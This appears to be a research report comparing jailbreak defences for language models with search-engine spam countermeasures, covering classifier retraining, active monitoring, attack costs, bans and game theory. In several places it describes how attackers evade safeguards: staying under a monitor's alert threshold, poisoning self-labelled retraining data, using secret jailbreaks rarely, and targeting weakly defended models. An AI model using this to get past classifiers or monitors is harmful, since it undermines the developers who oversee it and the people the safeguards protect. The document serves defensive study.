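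A developer that can't work on every attack at once can build up a backlog. Sangfor's staff could handle three or four new threats a month by hand, but 15 appeared in two months in spring 2026. At the old pace, seven to nine would still have been waiting after those two months, and the average delay would have kept growing.

The automatic system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. Some of the threats were new harmful subjects, such as gambling, rather than jailbreaks. At one new threat every four days and 16 hours to block each, the exposed share would be 15%. But the 16 hours are counted from when staff start working on a threat. If it first took a week to notice each threat, the share would be 85%, and even instant retraining would lower it only to 83%. Once retraining takes less than a day, a developer probably gains more from finding attacks sooner than from retraining faster.

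In its 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its weapons safeguards would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the formula, that means T is at least 4.5 to 9.5 times D. If fixes took five days, such a jailbreak could appear no more often than once every 22 to 47 days. The estimate is a forecast based on Anthropic's tests and judgement, not a measurement.

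Anthropic considered this level of exposure acceptable because it believed that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for two days would be of limited use to that person, but it could be enough for someone who needs only one answer.

### Ten months of jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*

Piet and colleagues measured drift using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

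The other 3,000 are a reconstruction of what people might have used. The researchers took 76 exploits from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten a day at random. Half the time they favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who followed the latest attacks. They then attached a different harmful request to each one.

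A detector trained on the first month and then left alone missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers compared it with a detector that they retrained every week. Each week, the current version labelled all the new messages, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. Weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

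Training the detector on its own labels worked here because new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for it to label them correctly, though with a little less confidence. Training on them restored its confidence, which prepared it for the next small change.

The method needs a good start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the false positive rate was 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
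|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One month | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A detector that started with one week of data and was retrained monthly missed 4.4%, so retraining achieved almost nothing. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector with the same starting data did slightly worse with weekly self-labelling than with no retraining. To save money, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the messages that the detector was least sure about, which are also the ones a detector is most likely to mislabel. Misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, again slightly worse than not retraining.

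To detect attacks unlike any before, the researchers designed a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a jailbreak does. If the model gives a harmful reply, a language model separates the exploit from the request. The system then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and tries them on a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the exploit a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak has to work with many requests, whatever its wording, and the test relies on this invariant.

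Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, at a false positive rate of 1%. That is worse than the retrained detector's result, but active monitoring did much better on two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that weren't in the data. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts that got harmful replies and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%. Active monitoring starts only after a harmful reply, so it can't protect against a jailbreak's first use. It also tends to miss exploits written for a single request.

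The main result applies only to jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, fitted into one message and could reuse with any request. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. People on JailbreakChat voted for exploits that worked on chat models, so the voting didn't favour exploits that the detector would miss. Attackers who tried to evade it might have caused faster and more abrupt drift.

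The reconstruction may also make detection look easier than it is. The 76 exploits appear about 40 times each on average, so a detector that has learned one gets credit each time it appears. And because the harmless messages came from a different source than nearly all the jailbreaks, a detector could have learned differences in style unrelated to jailbreaking.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed relying on quick fixes as an alternative to building a defence that nobody can break. They tested how much a defence could learn from a single successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, with different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to update five defences.

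The best defence was an input classifier retrained on the imitations. On average across three chat models, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and that of altered variants, such as those using a different code to disguise the request, more than 15-fold. Without the imitations, attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations. Automatically written word patterns also worked well on attacks of the same kinds but did considerably worse on the variants.

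Peng and colleagues chose the variants before they trained the defences, so nobody designed an attack against the updated classifier. They warned that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it. They also thought rapid response would suit cases where each failure does little harm, because an attack has to succeed before the developer can learn from it.

Anthropic later tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than one using variants made by researchers, because people wrote the later attacks while trying to win a reward. But these attackers were targeting the old classifier, and might have done better if they could have practised on the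 new one.

Sangfor's system uses a similar method on live traffic. Ming and colleagues tested six of the new threats it dealt with, and before retraining, the classifier failed in opposite ways on two of them. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. With role-play, it caught 97% of harmful requests but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. Retraining raised detection for gambling to 99% and cut false positives for role-play to 1.7%. Updating a classifier to stop a new attack can therefore also help honest users, if the old classifier was blocking harmless requests that looked like the attack.

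The final version also had F1 scores between 92 and 97 on three published attacks it hadn't trained on, though it had trained on others that used the same general techniques. The only threat the system couldn't handle was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that wrote Sangfor's examples were also weak in that language, and staff took over after two failed rounds.

### How retraining can go wrong

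When a detector labels its own training data, any jailbreak it misses enters the next training set as a harmless example, and retraining teaches the detector to keep missing it. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector caught 12% of the 1,200 GCG prompts they tried. If it had then trained on its own labels, more than 1,000 jailbreaks would have entered the data marked as harmless.

Some systems therefore look for messages that are unlike their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains only when a message is unusual enough by a statistical measure. Ming and colleagues found that this worked to some extent for the jailbreaks they tested, since jailbreaks tend to look unusual. But two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language never triggered retraining, so the system never learned to catch them. A jailbreak reworded into plain, fluent prose might get past it in the same way.

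Sangfor also measures how far each message is from the ten most similar training examples, mainly to find new harmful subjects. It flags a message as unusual if this distance exceeds a limit, set so that about 1% of the training data would exceed it. If ordinary traffic exceeded the limit at the same rate, a service with a million messages a day would flag about 10,000 of them. The system therefore groups similar flagged messages and alerts the staff only when a group has at least 30 members. This saves work, but someone who uses a new method fewer than 30 times may never trigger an alert.

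*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes watching the whole stream of attacks instead of judging messages one at a time. Its detector signals when the mix of attacks has changed enough for the developer to investigate or recalibrate. The statistics have to allow for continuous checking, because a 1% chance of a false alarm each day means about a 97% chance of at least one in a year.

Attackers can also supply misleading data on purpose. An attacker who knows that a service retrains its classifier on its own traffic could send many harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, so that the classifier learns to treat that style as safe. Sangfor has a person confirm new threats, partly to prevent this. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates its knowledge without human intervention, using its own feedback and new jailbreak research that it finds by searching. This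 avoids waiting for staff but removes the check that Sangfor relies on. Neither the Sangfor study nor Piet and colleagues' study tested deliberate poisoning, so we don't know how much effort it would take.

Retraining on new attacks can make a classifier forget old ones. Sangfor avoids this by training each version from the original base model on the examples it has kept from every round. After five more updates, the F1 score for classical Chinese requests had fallen only from 96.7 to 96.2. Starting afresh also lets staff discard a bad version without passing its faults on to the next. However, the training data keep growing, even though Sangfor keeps only 50 to 70% of each batch, and Piet and colleagues expected the cost to become a problem over several years.

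Developers can easily test a classifier on old attacks, but a fix can also weaken it against attacks that nobody has reported yet, for which they have no test set. When Sangfor gave its classifier extra training during the role-play update, scores improved on every threat the classifier had already learned. But the score for requests disguised in mathematical symbols, which Sangfor hadn't yet trained it on, fell from 73 to 69.

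The most serious problem may be attackers who test against the live system. They learn something from each refusal, and after an update they can start again from the attack that used to work. The twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had mostly done well against fixed attacks, and a retrained classifier that has faced only old attacks could be just as weak. Retraining helps against these attackers only if each new search takes them more work than the last. Anthropic expected its system to become more robust over time, because training against one category of jailbreak had also helped against others, but it acknowledged that some future attacks would probably get around these measures entirely.

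Testing against the live system is risky for the attacker, because failed attempts leave a record that monitors can find. An attacker who finds a working method can reduce the risk by using it rarely and telling nobody. In the formula, this makes D very large for that attack. Anthropic thought such secret jailbreaks were unlikely to give anyone lasting help, because the attacker would have to find one well before everyone else searching for jailbreaks to report or publish.

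### How often search engines update their spam filters

Google's Penguin filter began running continuously in 2016. Until then, Google had periodically refreshed the whole list of affected sites at once, and the last refresh came after nearly two years, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*. A link scheme that started at a random time during that wait would have run for about a year on average before Penguin caught it, though Google's other systems might have caught it sooner. Honest site owners who had cleaned up their links also had to wait. Illyes (2016), in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm*, announced that changes would take effect soon after Google next crawled and indexed a page.

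A filter that runs continuously can still get worse if it isn't retrained, as Piet and colleagues' fixed detector did even though it checked every message as it arrived. Google says its spam systems run all the time and that it occasionally improves them, for instance so that SpamBrain, its AI-based system, can catch new types of spam. It announces notable improvements as spam updates but may make smaller ones without announcing them, so the public record may show only part of the retraining.

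Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, counts 15 announced updates since June 2021, or about one every four and a half months. They came closer together in 2026. The March update started 210 days after the August 2025 one, and the next three followed at intervals of 92, 55 and 37 days. At the five-year pace, if a new spamming technique appeared at a random time and only an announced update could stop it, it would last more than two months on average.

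Once Google has an update ready, releasing it can take from under a day to several weeks. The *August 2026 spam update* (2026) took 2 days and 16 hours. The next one took much longer, and Google called it a normal update without explaining the difference. These times cover only the last step of the cycle, as do the days that Anthropic sometimes needed to deploy a classifier. They don't include how long the spam had been working before Google had a fix. Outside researchers have measured that only for particular campaigns, such as those run by botnets or sellers of counterfeit goods.

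Mistakes can also last longer in search than in chat. A site that changes its pages after a spam update may have to wait months for Google's automated systems to detect that it now follows the rules. But a chat user whose harmless request was blocked can reword it at once, and the original wording will work as soon as the developer deploys a better classifier.

The slow response also makes it harder for spammers to experiment. A spammer who changes a page has to wait for Google to crawl it again, and may not know which change affected its rank. A jailbreaker usually learns within seconds whether a new wording worked. If a chat developer updated its classifier only every few months, attackers would have months to practise against the same version.

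## What attacks and defences cost each side

A spammer or jailbreaker has to weigh the likely gain from another attack against its cost. Researchers have measured parts of both, mostly between 2011 and 2014 for search and in 2025 and 2026 for chat models.

### When another attack is worth making

An attacker who wants a profit will make another attack if

value per success × successes before blocking > cost of finding the attack + cost of running it.

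A success might be a sale for a spammer or a useful answer for a jailbreaker. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) states the same rule for email spam, which stays profitable as long as its revenue exceeds its cost.

Suppose a jailbreak costs $300 to find, and each answer is worth $2 to the attacker and costs 10 cents to obtain. The attacker gains $1.90 per answer and needs 158 answers to break even. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 100 answers, the attacker loses $110 and has no reason to look for another like it. But an attacker who has already found one will keep using it while it works, since each answer brings in more than it costs to obtain.

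Searches can also fail. If only one in five finds a working attack, each working attack costs as much as five searches on average.

A defender can try to change any of these amounts. Better filters make attacks more expensive to find, faster retraining reduces the number of successes, and account bans make attacks more expensive to run. Closing a spammer's bank account makes each success worth less.

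### The price of reworded text

Rewording cost search spammers almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that The Best Spinner cost $77 a year, and that sellers advertised 500 articles, spun and posted, for $5, or one cent each. People who rewrote articles by hand earned $2 to $8 an hour. If an article took them half an hour, it would have cost $1 to $4, or 100 to 400 times as much as a spun one.

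At one cent per article, a spammer can afford to have a search engine ignore 99 of every 100 copies, because each surviving copy still costs only a dollar. A detector that forced spammers to rewrite by hand would have raised the cost by at least as much, even if it caught none of the handwritten copies. Language models have presumably made it harder to raise spammers' costs this way, because spammers can now get fluent rewrites without paying a person.

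### Counterfeit shops and their replacements

Spammers also need pages that rank, somewhere to send visitors and a way to take payment. Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) studied these parts of the business for counterfeit luxury goods in *Search + Seizure*. From November 2013 to July 2014, they ran daily Google searches on 16 brands and product types, using 100 search terms for each, and checked the top 100 results. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, which spammers had pushed up the rankings to bring in customers. These led through about 27,000 doorway sites to 7,484 shops. The researchers traced 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns, which ran 11% of the shops.

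The counterfeit shops had large profit margins. A copy of a $2,400 handbag sold for about $250 and could cost as little as $20 to make. The researchers estimated sales by placing test orders and stopping before they paid. The shops numbered orders in sequence, so the difference between two test order numbers showed how many orders other people had placed in between.

One shop selling fake Chanel goods had left its visitor statistics public. It had 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and about one visit in 151 led to an order. If every order was for a $250 handbag that cost $20 to make, the shop earned about $2,300 a day before shipping, card fees and the cost of its doorway pages. The true figure was probably lower, because customers got an order number before they paid and some would have backed out.

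Google could demote the doorway pages or warn searchers that a site might be hacked. Most of the doorways were hacked sites, but the warning appeared on only 2.5% of the poisoned results, partly because Google usually labelled only a site's home page and the spam was often on other pages. Labelling every poisoned result on the sites Google had already labelled would have raised coverage to only 3.7%, so the larger problem was sites it hadn't labelled at all.

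Google took between 13 and 32 days on average to label a doorway, excluding doorways it never labelled and those it had labelled before the researchers first saw them. The range is wide because a doorway could vanish from the results for a while and come back with a label.

Luxury brands went to court to seize the shops' domain names. In about two years, two firms acting for brands seized almost 40,000 domains. Yet only 290 (3.9%) of the shops studied lost their domains while the researchers were watching. A new domain cost a few dollars, and seizing one through the courts could cost 50 to 100 times as much. The firms often put hundreds of domains into one case, presumably to spread the cost, but this meant acting less often. The seized shops had been in the search results for 48 to 68 days on average, depending on the firm and how the researchers dated the seizure.

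Campaigns sent their visitors to new shops after 187 of the 290 seizures. The switch took an average of 7 days after one firm's seizures and 15 days after the other's. A week without sales would have cost the Chanel shop about $16,000 by the estimate above, so an interruption could cost much more than a new domain. But a campaign that kept spare domains could avoid most of the loss. One campaign switched to a new shop within 24 hours of a seizure, and the Chanel shop had already moved to its second domain when the brand seized the first.

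Large campaigns also sold many brands at once, in one case about thirty, so they could shift their effort to other brands when one became troublesome. Wang, Der and colleagues therefore recommended acting against whole campaigns instead of individual shops. This seems feasible because 52 campaigns produced over half of the spam, but brands would have to work together, or a search engine would have to act for all of them.

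The study's evidence that Google's penalties reduced sales is weaker than it first appears. In December 2013 the poisoned results of a large campaign called KEY dropped sharply, and orders at its shops fell soon afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them. KEY's shops later stopped processing orders. If the owners were already closing the business, that would explain both declines.

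Another campaign had almost no top-ten results for most of March 2014, but its orders stayed high. This is surprising if the first page of results gets about 95% of clicks. The researchers may have missed some of the campaign's traffic because they tracked a limited set of search terms. At the Chanel shop, fewer than half of the doorways that sent visitors had shown up in the researchers' searches.

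### A spam network that lost its main source of income

In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) had earlier studied a single spam operation, a network of hacked websites that all ran the same software. The owner of one of the sites gave them a copy of the software, which they used to monitor the network for nine months.

The network seems to have been cheap to run. It had only 695 active sites on average, and many stayed in it for months. When the researchers warned nearly 70 site owners, only seven removed the software. The operator didn't have to keep every site up to date, either. A month after one update, a third of the sites were still running an old version that promoted outdated search terms.

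Even so, the network could push its pages up Google's results for a popular search within 24 hours. Google took more than 48 hours to start countering them. For ten days in April 2011, the network produced 58% of the cloaked results the researchers found for trending searches.

At the time, most of its visitors ended up at fake antivirus programs, which frighten people into paying for protection they don't need. In mid-2011 the FBI acted against that trade. The number of poisoned results fell after June, and from July to October hardly any of the remaining ones sent visitors to a scam. The operator tried advertising schemes, malicious downloads and pirated software, but never on the same scale. The researchers concluded that cutting off the income had worked much better than cleaning up hacked sites or labelling search results.

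The timing fits, but this is one network with nothing to compare it to. Its active results had already fallen substantially from late April, as Google labelled more of them and owners cleaned up their sites. After September 2011 the network switched to search terms that the researchers weren't following, so low counts from then on are a poor measure of its activity.

Better evidence comes from where the operator sent Windows users. Until August, the network sent Mac and Linux users, but not Windows users, to a pay-per-click advertising scheme that paid less than fake antivirus programs. From August it sent Windows users there too. The operator would have had little reason to do this if the antivirus scam had still been paying. The FBI's action therefore probably reduced what each visitor was worth, although it may not account for the whole fall in spam.

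### Cutting off card payments

Spammers can easily replace a website, but few banks will take their customers' payments. Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, argued in Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam* that if defenders only fix technical holes that matter little to the business, "the enterprise will continue".

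To take card payments, a seller needs a merchant account at a bank in the Visa or Mastercard network. If the business is risky, the bank commonly holds back 10% of the seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A brand owner can buy something from a suspect seller, find out which bank took the payment and complain to the card network, which can fine the bank if it keeps the seller as a customer.

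*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) puts the price of the test purchase used for a payment complaint at a few tens of dollars. The seller may lose all the money the bank has held back, often more than $1 million, and spend weeks finding another bank. Payment complaints usually cost the attacker far more than the defender, whereas domain seizures cost the defender 50 to 100 times as much as the attacker.

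The researchers followed 40 programmes that used independent advertisers to sell goods, mainly medicines and pirated software. Whenever a programme stopped using a merchant account, the researchers checked what happened to their next purchase from that programme.

| Next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
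| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, as did all later ones | 18% | 21% |

Complaints seem to have forced sellers to change banks, which is expensive, but they made little difference to how many sellers lost the ability to take cards altogether. Among pharmacies, 4 of 32 accounts (12.5%) lost that ability after a complaint, compared with 18% of accounts that had no complaint. For software, the figures were 6 of 16 (37.5%) and 18%, a large difference that could easily be chance with so few accounts.

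Other evidence suggests that the complaints against software sellers worked. One large manufacturer targeted all the programmes selling pirated software and pursued each new account they opened. In late November 2011, one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A post on a Russian forum soon reported that every programme of this kind had closed. An unrelated banking crisis affected one of the four banks these sellers relied on at the same time, which would explain some of the disruption, but not why sellers had so much trouble at other banks.

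The remaining sellers found ways around the complaints, usually at some cost to themselves. Some pharmacies asked new customers for a scan of their ID to keep out test buyers, and one advertiser said only about 10% of orders were then going through. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, which left it with no right to complain. Another seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Virus Bulletin had warned in 2011 that closing the three banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

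Levchenko and colleagues studied email spam, and McCoy and colleagues studied sellers who advertised through several channels, so neither payment study was specifically about search spam. But a seller needs the same merchant account however the customers arrive, so losing it also makes visitors from search worth less.

### The price of a new jailbreak

Some of the clearest public prices for jailbreaks are the bounties that developers offer to people who report them. Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 to $25,000 per universal jailbreak, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

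HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. Four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another with a nearly universal one, and two with several different jailbreaks. The rewards averaged about $162 per participant, so Anthropic paid little in rewards for the amount of testing it received.

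A developer decides how much bounty to offer for a jailbreak, and a criminal might pay more or less. Anthropic has contractors watch black markets for jailbreaks, so it evidently expects to find some there. But jailbreaks are awkward to sell, because a buyer can copy one for free and every additional user makes the developer more likely to notice. A seller could keep the text secret by running the jailbreak for customers, but would then need accounts with the developer and a way to collect payments.

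The main cost of searching for jailbreaks by hand is labour. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the universal jailbreaks in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues cost an average of $2,700 to find against Anthropic's old pair of classifiers and $10,000 against the exchange classifier. These figures leave out the time of everyone who searched and found nothing. People spent 1,736 hours searching for a universal jailbreak against the final system and found none. If discoveries happen at random and take less than 580 hours ($58,000) on average, the chance of finding none in that time is below 5%.

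Automated searches can be far cheaper, at least against weaker defences. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the research group FAR.AI ran on current models in July 2026. FAR.AI's program combined techniques at random from a collection of 67, most of them already public. A combination counted as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Experts also put together 500 combinations by hand.

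| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost to find one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

For Grok 4.5, expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77%. The experts mostly used a few effective techniques, and they succeeded in the same fields where random search did. Timm and colleagues argue that developers could prevent these failures with methods their competitors have already described and deployed. So the low prices reflect how much each company has done to defend its models more than any general limit on defence.

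The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because the test left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses. Such attacks can be cheap to run once built. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports spending $330 on 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 on 800,000 queries against GPT-5's input classifier. The attack took months to develop, and running it produced many flagged messages.

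An attacker who had to repeat those months of work would pay mainly for skilled labour. Someone who got the finished program from its makers would pay only for the queries and for accounts to send them from. The cost of an attack can therefore depend more on how widely the software spreads than on the price of computing. The same was true of spinning, since a spammer could buy a spinner for $77 without knowing how to build one.

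### How bans add to the cost

Jailbreakers who use a company's service also need accounts. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes comparing attacks by how many times they call the target model, because every attack on such a service has to call the model and companies restrict those calls with quotas and rate limits.

Bans could make an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of queries much more expensive. Suppose half of 660,000 queries triggered a flag and the developer closed each account after 100 flags. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries themselves. This example is only illustrative, but it shows why a developer might care more about noticing a search than about blocking every message in it.

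A company can also make replacement accounts more expensive. Google (2015) reported that it had made its accounts 30 to 40% more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals registered them in bulk. In the example, a 35% rise would add nearly $6,000 to the cost of the attack, but almost nothing for a patient jailbreaker who used only three accounts. Stricter identity checks would raise the price further, but honest customers would have to go through them too.

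### What developers and their users pay

A developer has to run its classifiers on every message, whether or not anyone is attacking. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computing this requires fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, that would cut the cost of the classifiers from $237 million to about $10 million a year.

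Retraining uses much less computing. Sangfor's six-hour training run on eight chips takes 48 chip-hours, which would cost about $120 at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. That is between the $58 and $278 it cost to find a universal jailbreak for each of the two weaker models. But Sangfor also pays for the language models that write its examples and the staff who confirm each threat.

Searching for weaknesses before release can be expensive. OpenAI used 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of its cyber testing, which would cost $300,000 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. A developer can spread such costs over millions of users, while an attacker working alone has to recover the cost of a search from their own gains.

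Honest users lose out when a classifier blocks their requests by mistake. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 0.1%, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would block about 1,000 harmless ones. If each request comes from a different person, the classifier would block about ten honest users for every harmful request, or 20 for every harmful request it catches if it misses half of them.

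When harmful requests are rare, the number of honest users flagged per harmful request is roughly the false positive rate divided by the harmful share of requests. The table applies this to the example and to the two refusal rates Anthropic has reported for its classifiers on real traffic. It treats all those refusals as mistakes.

| Harmful share of requests | 0.38% (2025 system) | 0.1% (example) | 0.05% (2026 system) |
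|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 380 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 | 500 |

Deterring attackers doesn't reduce this burden on honest users. In the example, the classifier would still flag about 1,000 harmless requests per million if attackers sent one harmful request instead of 100. To reduce it, the developer would have to improve the classifier, loosen it or use a milder penalty, such as sending flagged requests to a weaker model.

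Most people would accept ten harmless requests being wrongly blocked to stop one person making a nerve agent, but probably not to stop one person writing an insulting poem. A classifier with the same error rates can therefore make sense for one subject but not for another.

### Which jailbreakers have an income to cut off

The payment studies suggest that defenders can do a lot by making successful attacks less profitable. This can work against jailbreakers who need money from other people. Someone who uses a model to write scam messages has to collect money from victims, and someone who sells access to a jailbroken model has to collect it from customers, much like sellers of pirated software. Card networks, banks and police can interfere with both without recognising any prompts, and rewording prompts wouldn't help an attacker keep a merchant account. The model's developer can pass on evidence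 but doesn't control the payments.

Many other jailbreakers have no such income. A curious person who wants a forbidden answer may give up after an hour, so even a modest defence can be enough. People who want recognition are harder to discourage, because they get it when they publish a screenshot and keep it after the jailbreak is fixed. But the developer also learns from the screenshot what to fix. Bounties give these people a reason to report a jailbreak privately first, and they let those who mainly want money earn it from the developer.

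The most worrying group is people who want to commit a harmful act. Timm and colleagues cite cases of individuals using AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups using them in their operations, and governments using them for cyberattacks. These users don't need customers, so there are no sales to disrupt. They may also value success far more than any sum a developer could make them spend. Making attacks harder or more expensive can still work against attackers who lack money, time or skill, but a government is unlikely to lack any of these.

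Bounty contests can't show how many jailbreakers belong to each group, because they attract people willing to report what they find. Automated tests like FAR.AI's can't show this either, because they measure what a jailbreak costs but not who would want one.

Even a determined attacker has little reason to pay to jailbreak a well-defended model unless it can provide help that other models can't. In July 2026, an attacker facing a price of $58,000 for such a jailbreak could instead find one for Grok 4.5 for about $58, or use a freely downloadable model. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who fail with one model could look for another, in which case the first developer would have protected its own service without preventing the attack.

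## What game models and proofs say about a stable outcome

An attacker who weighs gains against effort must also consider the defender's response. If a jailbreak works, the developer blocks it, and the attacker must decide whether to look for another. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way. In the simplest models of spam and jailbreaks, a defender picks a classifier, and an attacker spends effort altering a text until the classifier lets it through. A pair of choices is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player would gain by changing only their own choice.

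### A game with two styles

Suppose an attacker can word a forbidden request in style A or style B. The developer has a filter for each style but runs only one at a time, because running both would block too many honest users. Whenever a request gets through, the attacker gains $10 before the developer notices and switches filters. Rewriting the request in the other style costs the attacker $4.

While filter A is running, the attacker uses style B. The developer switches to filter B, so the attacker pays $4 to switch back to style A and gains $10, for a net gain of $6. The developer then switches back to filter A, and the cycle repeats without end.

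If rewriting cost $12, the attacker would lose $2 by rewriting and would give up the next time they were blocked. The developer would then have no reason to switch filters, so the game would be stable. But if new software cut the cost to $1, rewriting would be profitable again and the cycle would restart.

This cycle counts as stabilisation rather than escalation. The players keep changing tactics, but each side spends the same amount every round, and the success rate is level when averaged over many rounds. Escalation requires rising costs. If each rewrite cost $1 more than the last, starting at $4, the attacker would rewrite six times and stop when the price reached $10. Escalation ends once an attack costs as much as it is worth, unless the prize grows or someone finds a cheaper method. Attackers who would pay almost anything continue until they run out of money or ideas.

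### Spam filters that allow for disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models email spam as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message whose total is too high. The spammer finds the lowest-cost changes that bring the total below the limit, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 units and each changed word cost one, so the spammer would change at most about 20 words.

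The researchers then built a second filter that allows for this. For each message, the filter identifies which spam messages a spammer could have disguised to look like that message and factors in their probabilities. They tested both filters on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by second filter |
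|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Neither filter blocked more than two honest messages. The second filter undid all the damage from added words but only most of it from synonyms, probably because added words leave the original spam words in place, while synonyms replace them.

These results depend on each player knowing the other's costs and methods exactly. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls that assumption unrealistic in security. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes a defender who has only a rough idea of the attacker's strategy. In the paper's spam tests, this defender still classified more than 90% of messages correctly under attack, and was more accurate when it knew more about the attacker.

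Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the defender's payoff never settled but alternated between two values. In one round the spammer added words that looked innocent, which made those words common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. The second filter still beat the ordinary one in every round. Each new filter learned only from the latest round, so a longer memory, like that of Sangfor's classifier, might have broken the cycle.

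Some versions of the game have a stable point. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if every change the spammer can make takes the same effort, a stable point always exists and a computer can find it reasonably fast. But the calculation needs the exact probability of every possible message, which nobody knows.

### What changes when the defender moves first

In the two-style game, moving first puts the developer at a disadvantage, because the attacker can find out which filter is running and choose the other style. The developer can avoid this by picking a filter at random for each message. Either style then gets through half the time, and the attacker gains nothing by rewriting. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar result for a more general game, where the defender's best choice amounts to flagging each message with some probability.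 The defender can learn these probabilities from experience, with little loss while learning.

A filter that blocks half of all attempts gives poor protection if attackers can retry without penalty, since five attempts would give them a 97% chance of success. It works much better if each failure carries a large penalty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) subtracts a penalty for detection from the attacker's reward, to represent the future attacks that an exposed attacker can no longer make. If each failed attempt in the two-style game led to a ban that cost the attacker $12, an average attempt would be worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $12, or −$1. The attacker would do better to stop, even though half of all attempts would still succeed.

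Moving first can also be an advantage. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who publishes a rule knowing that people will adjust to it. Its example is a school that admits children with many books at home, because such children tend to do well. Parents can respond by buying books that nobody reads. If the school knows what books cost and what a place is worth to parents, it can set the requirement high enough to account for these extra books.

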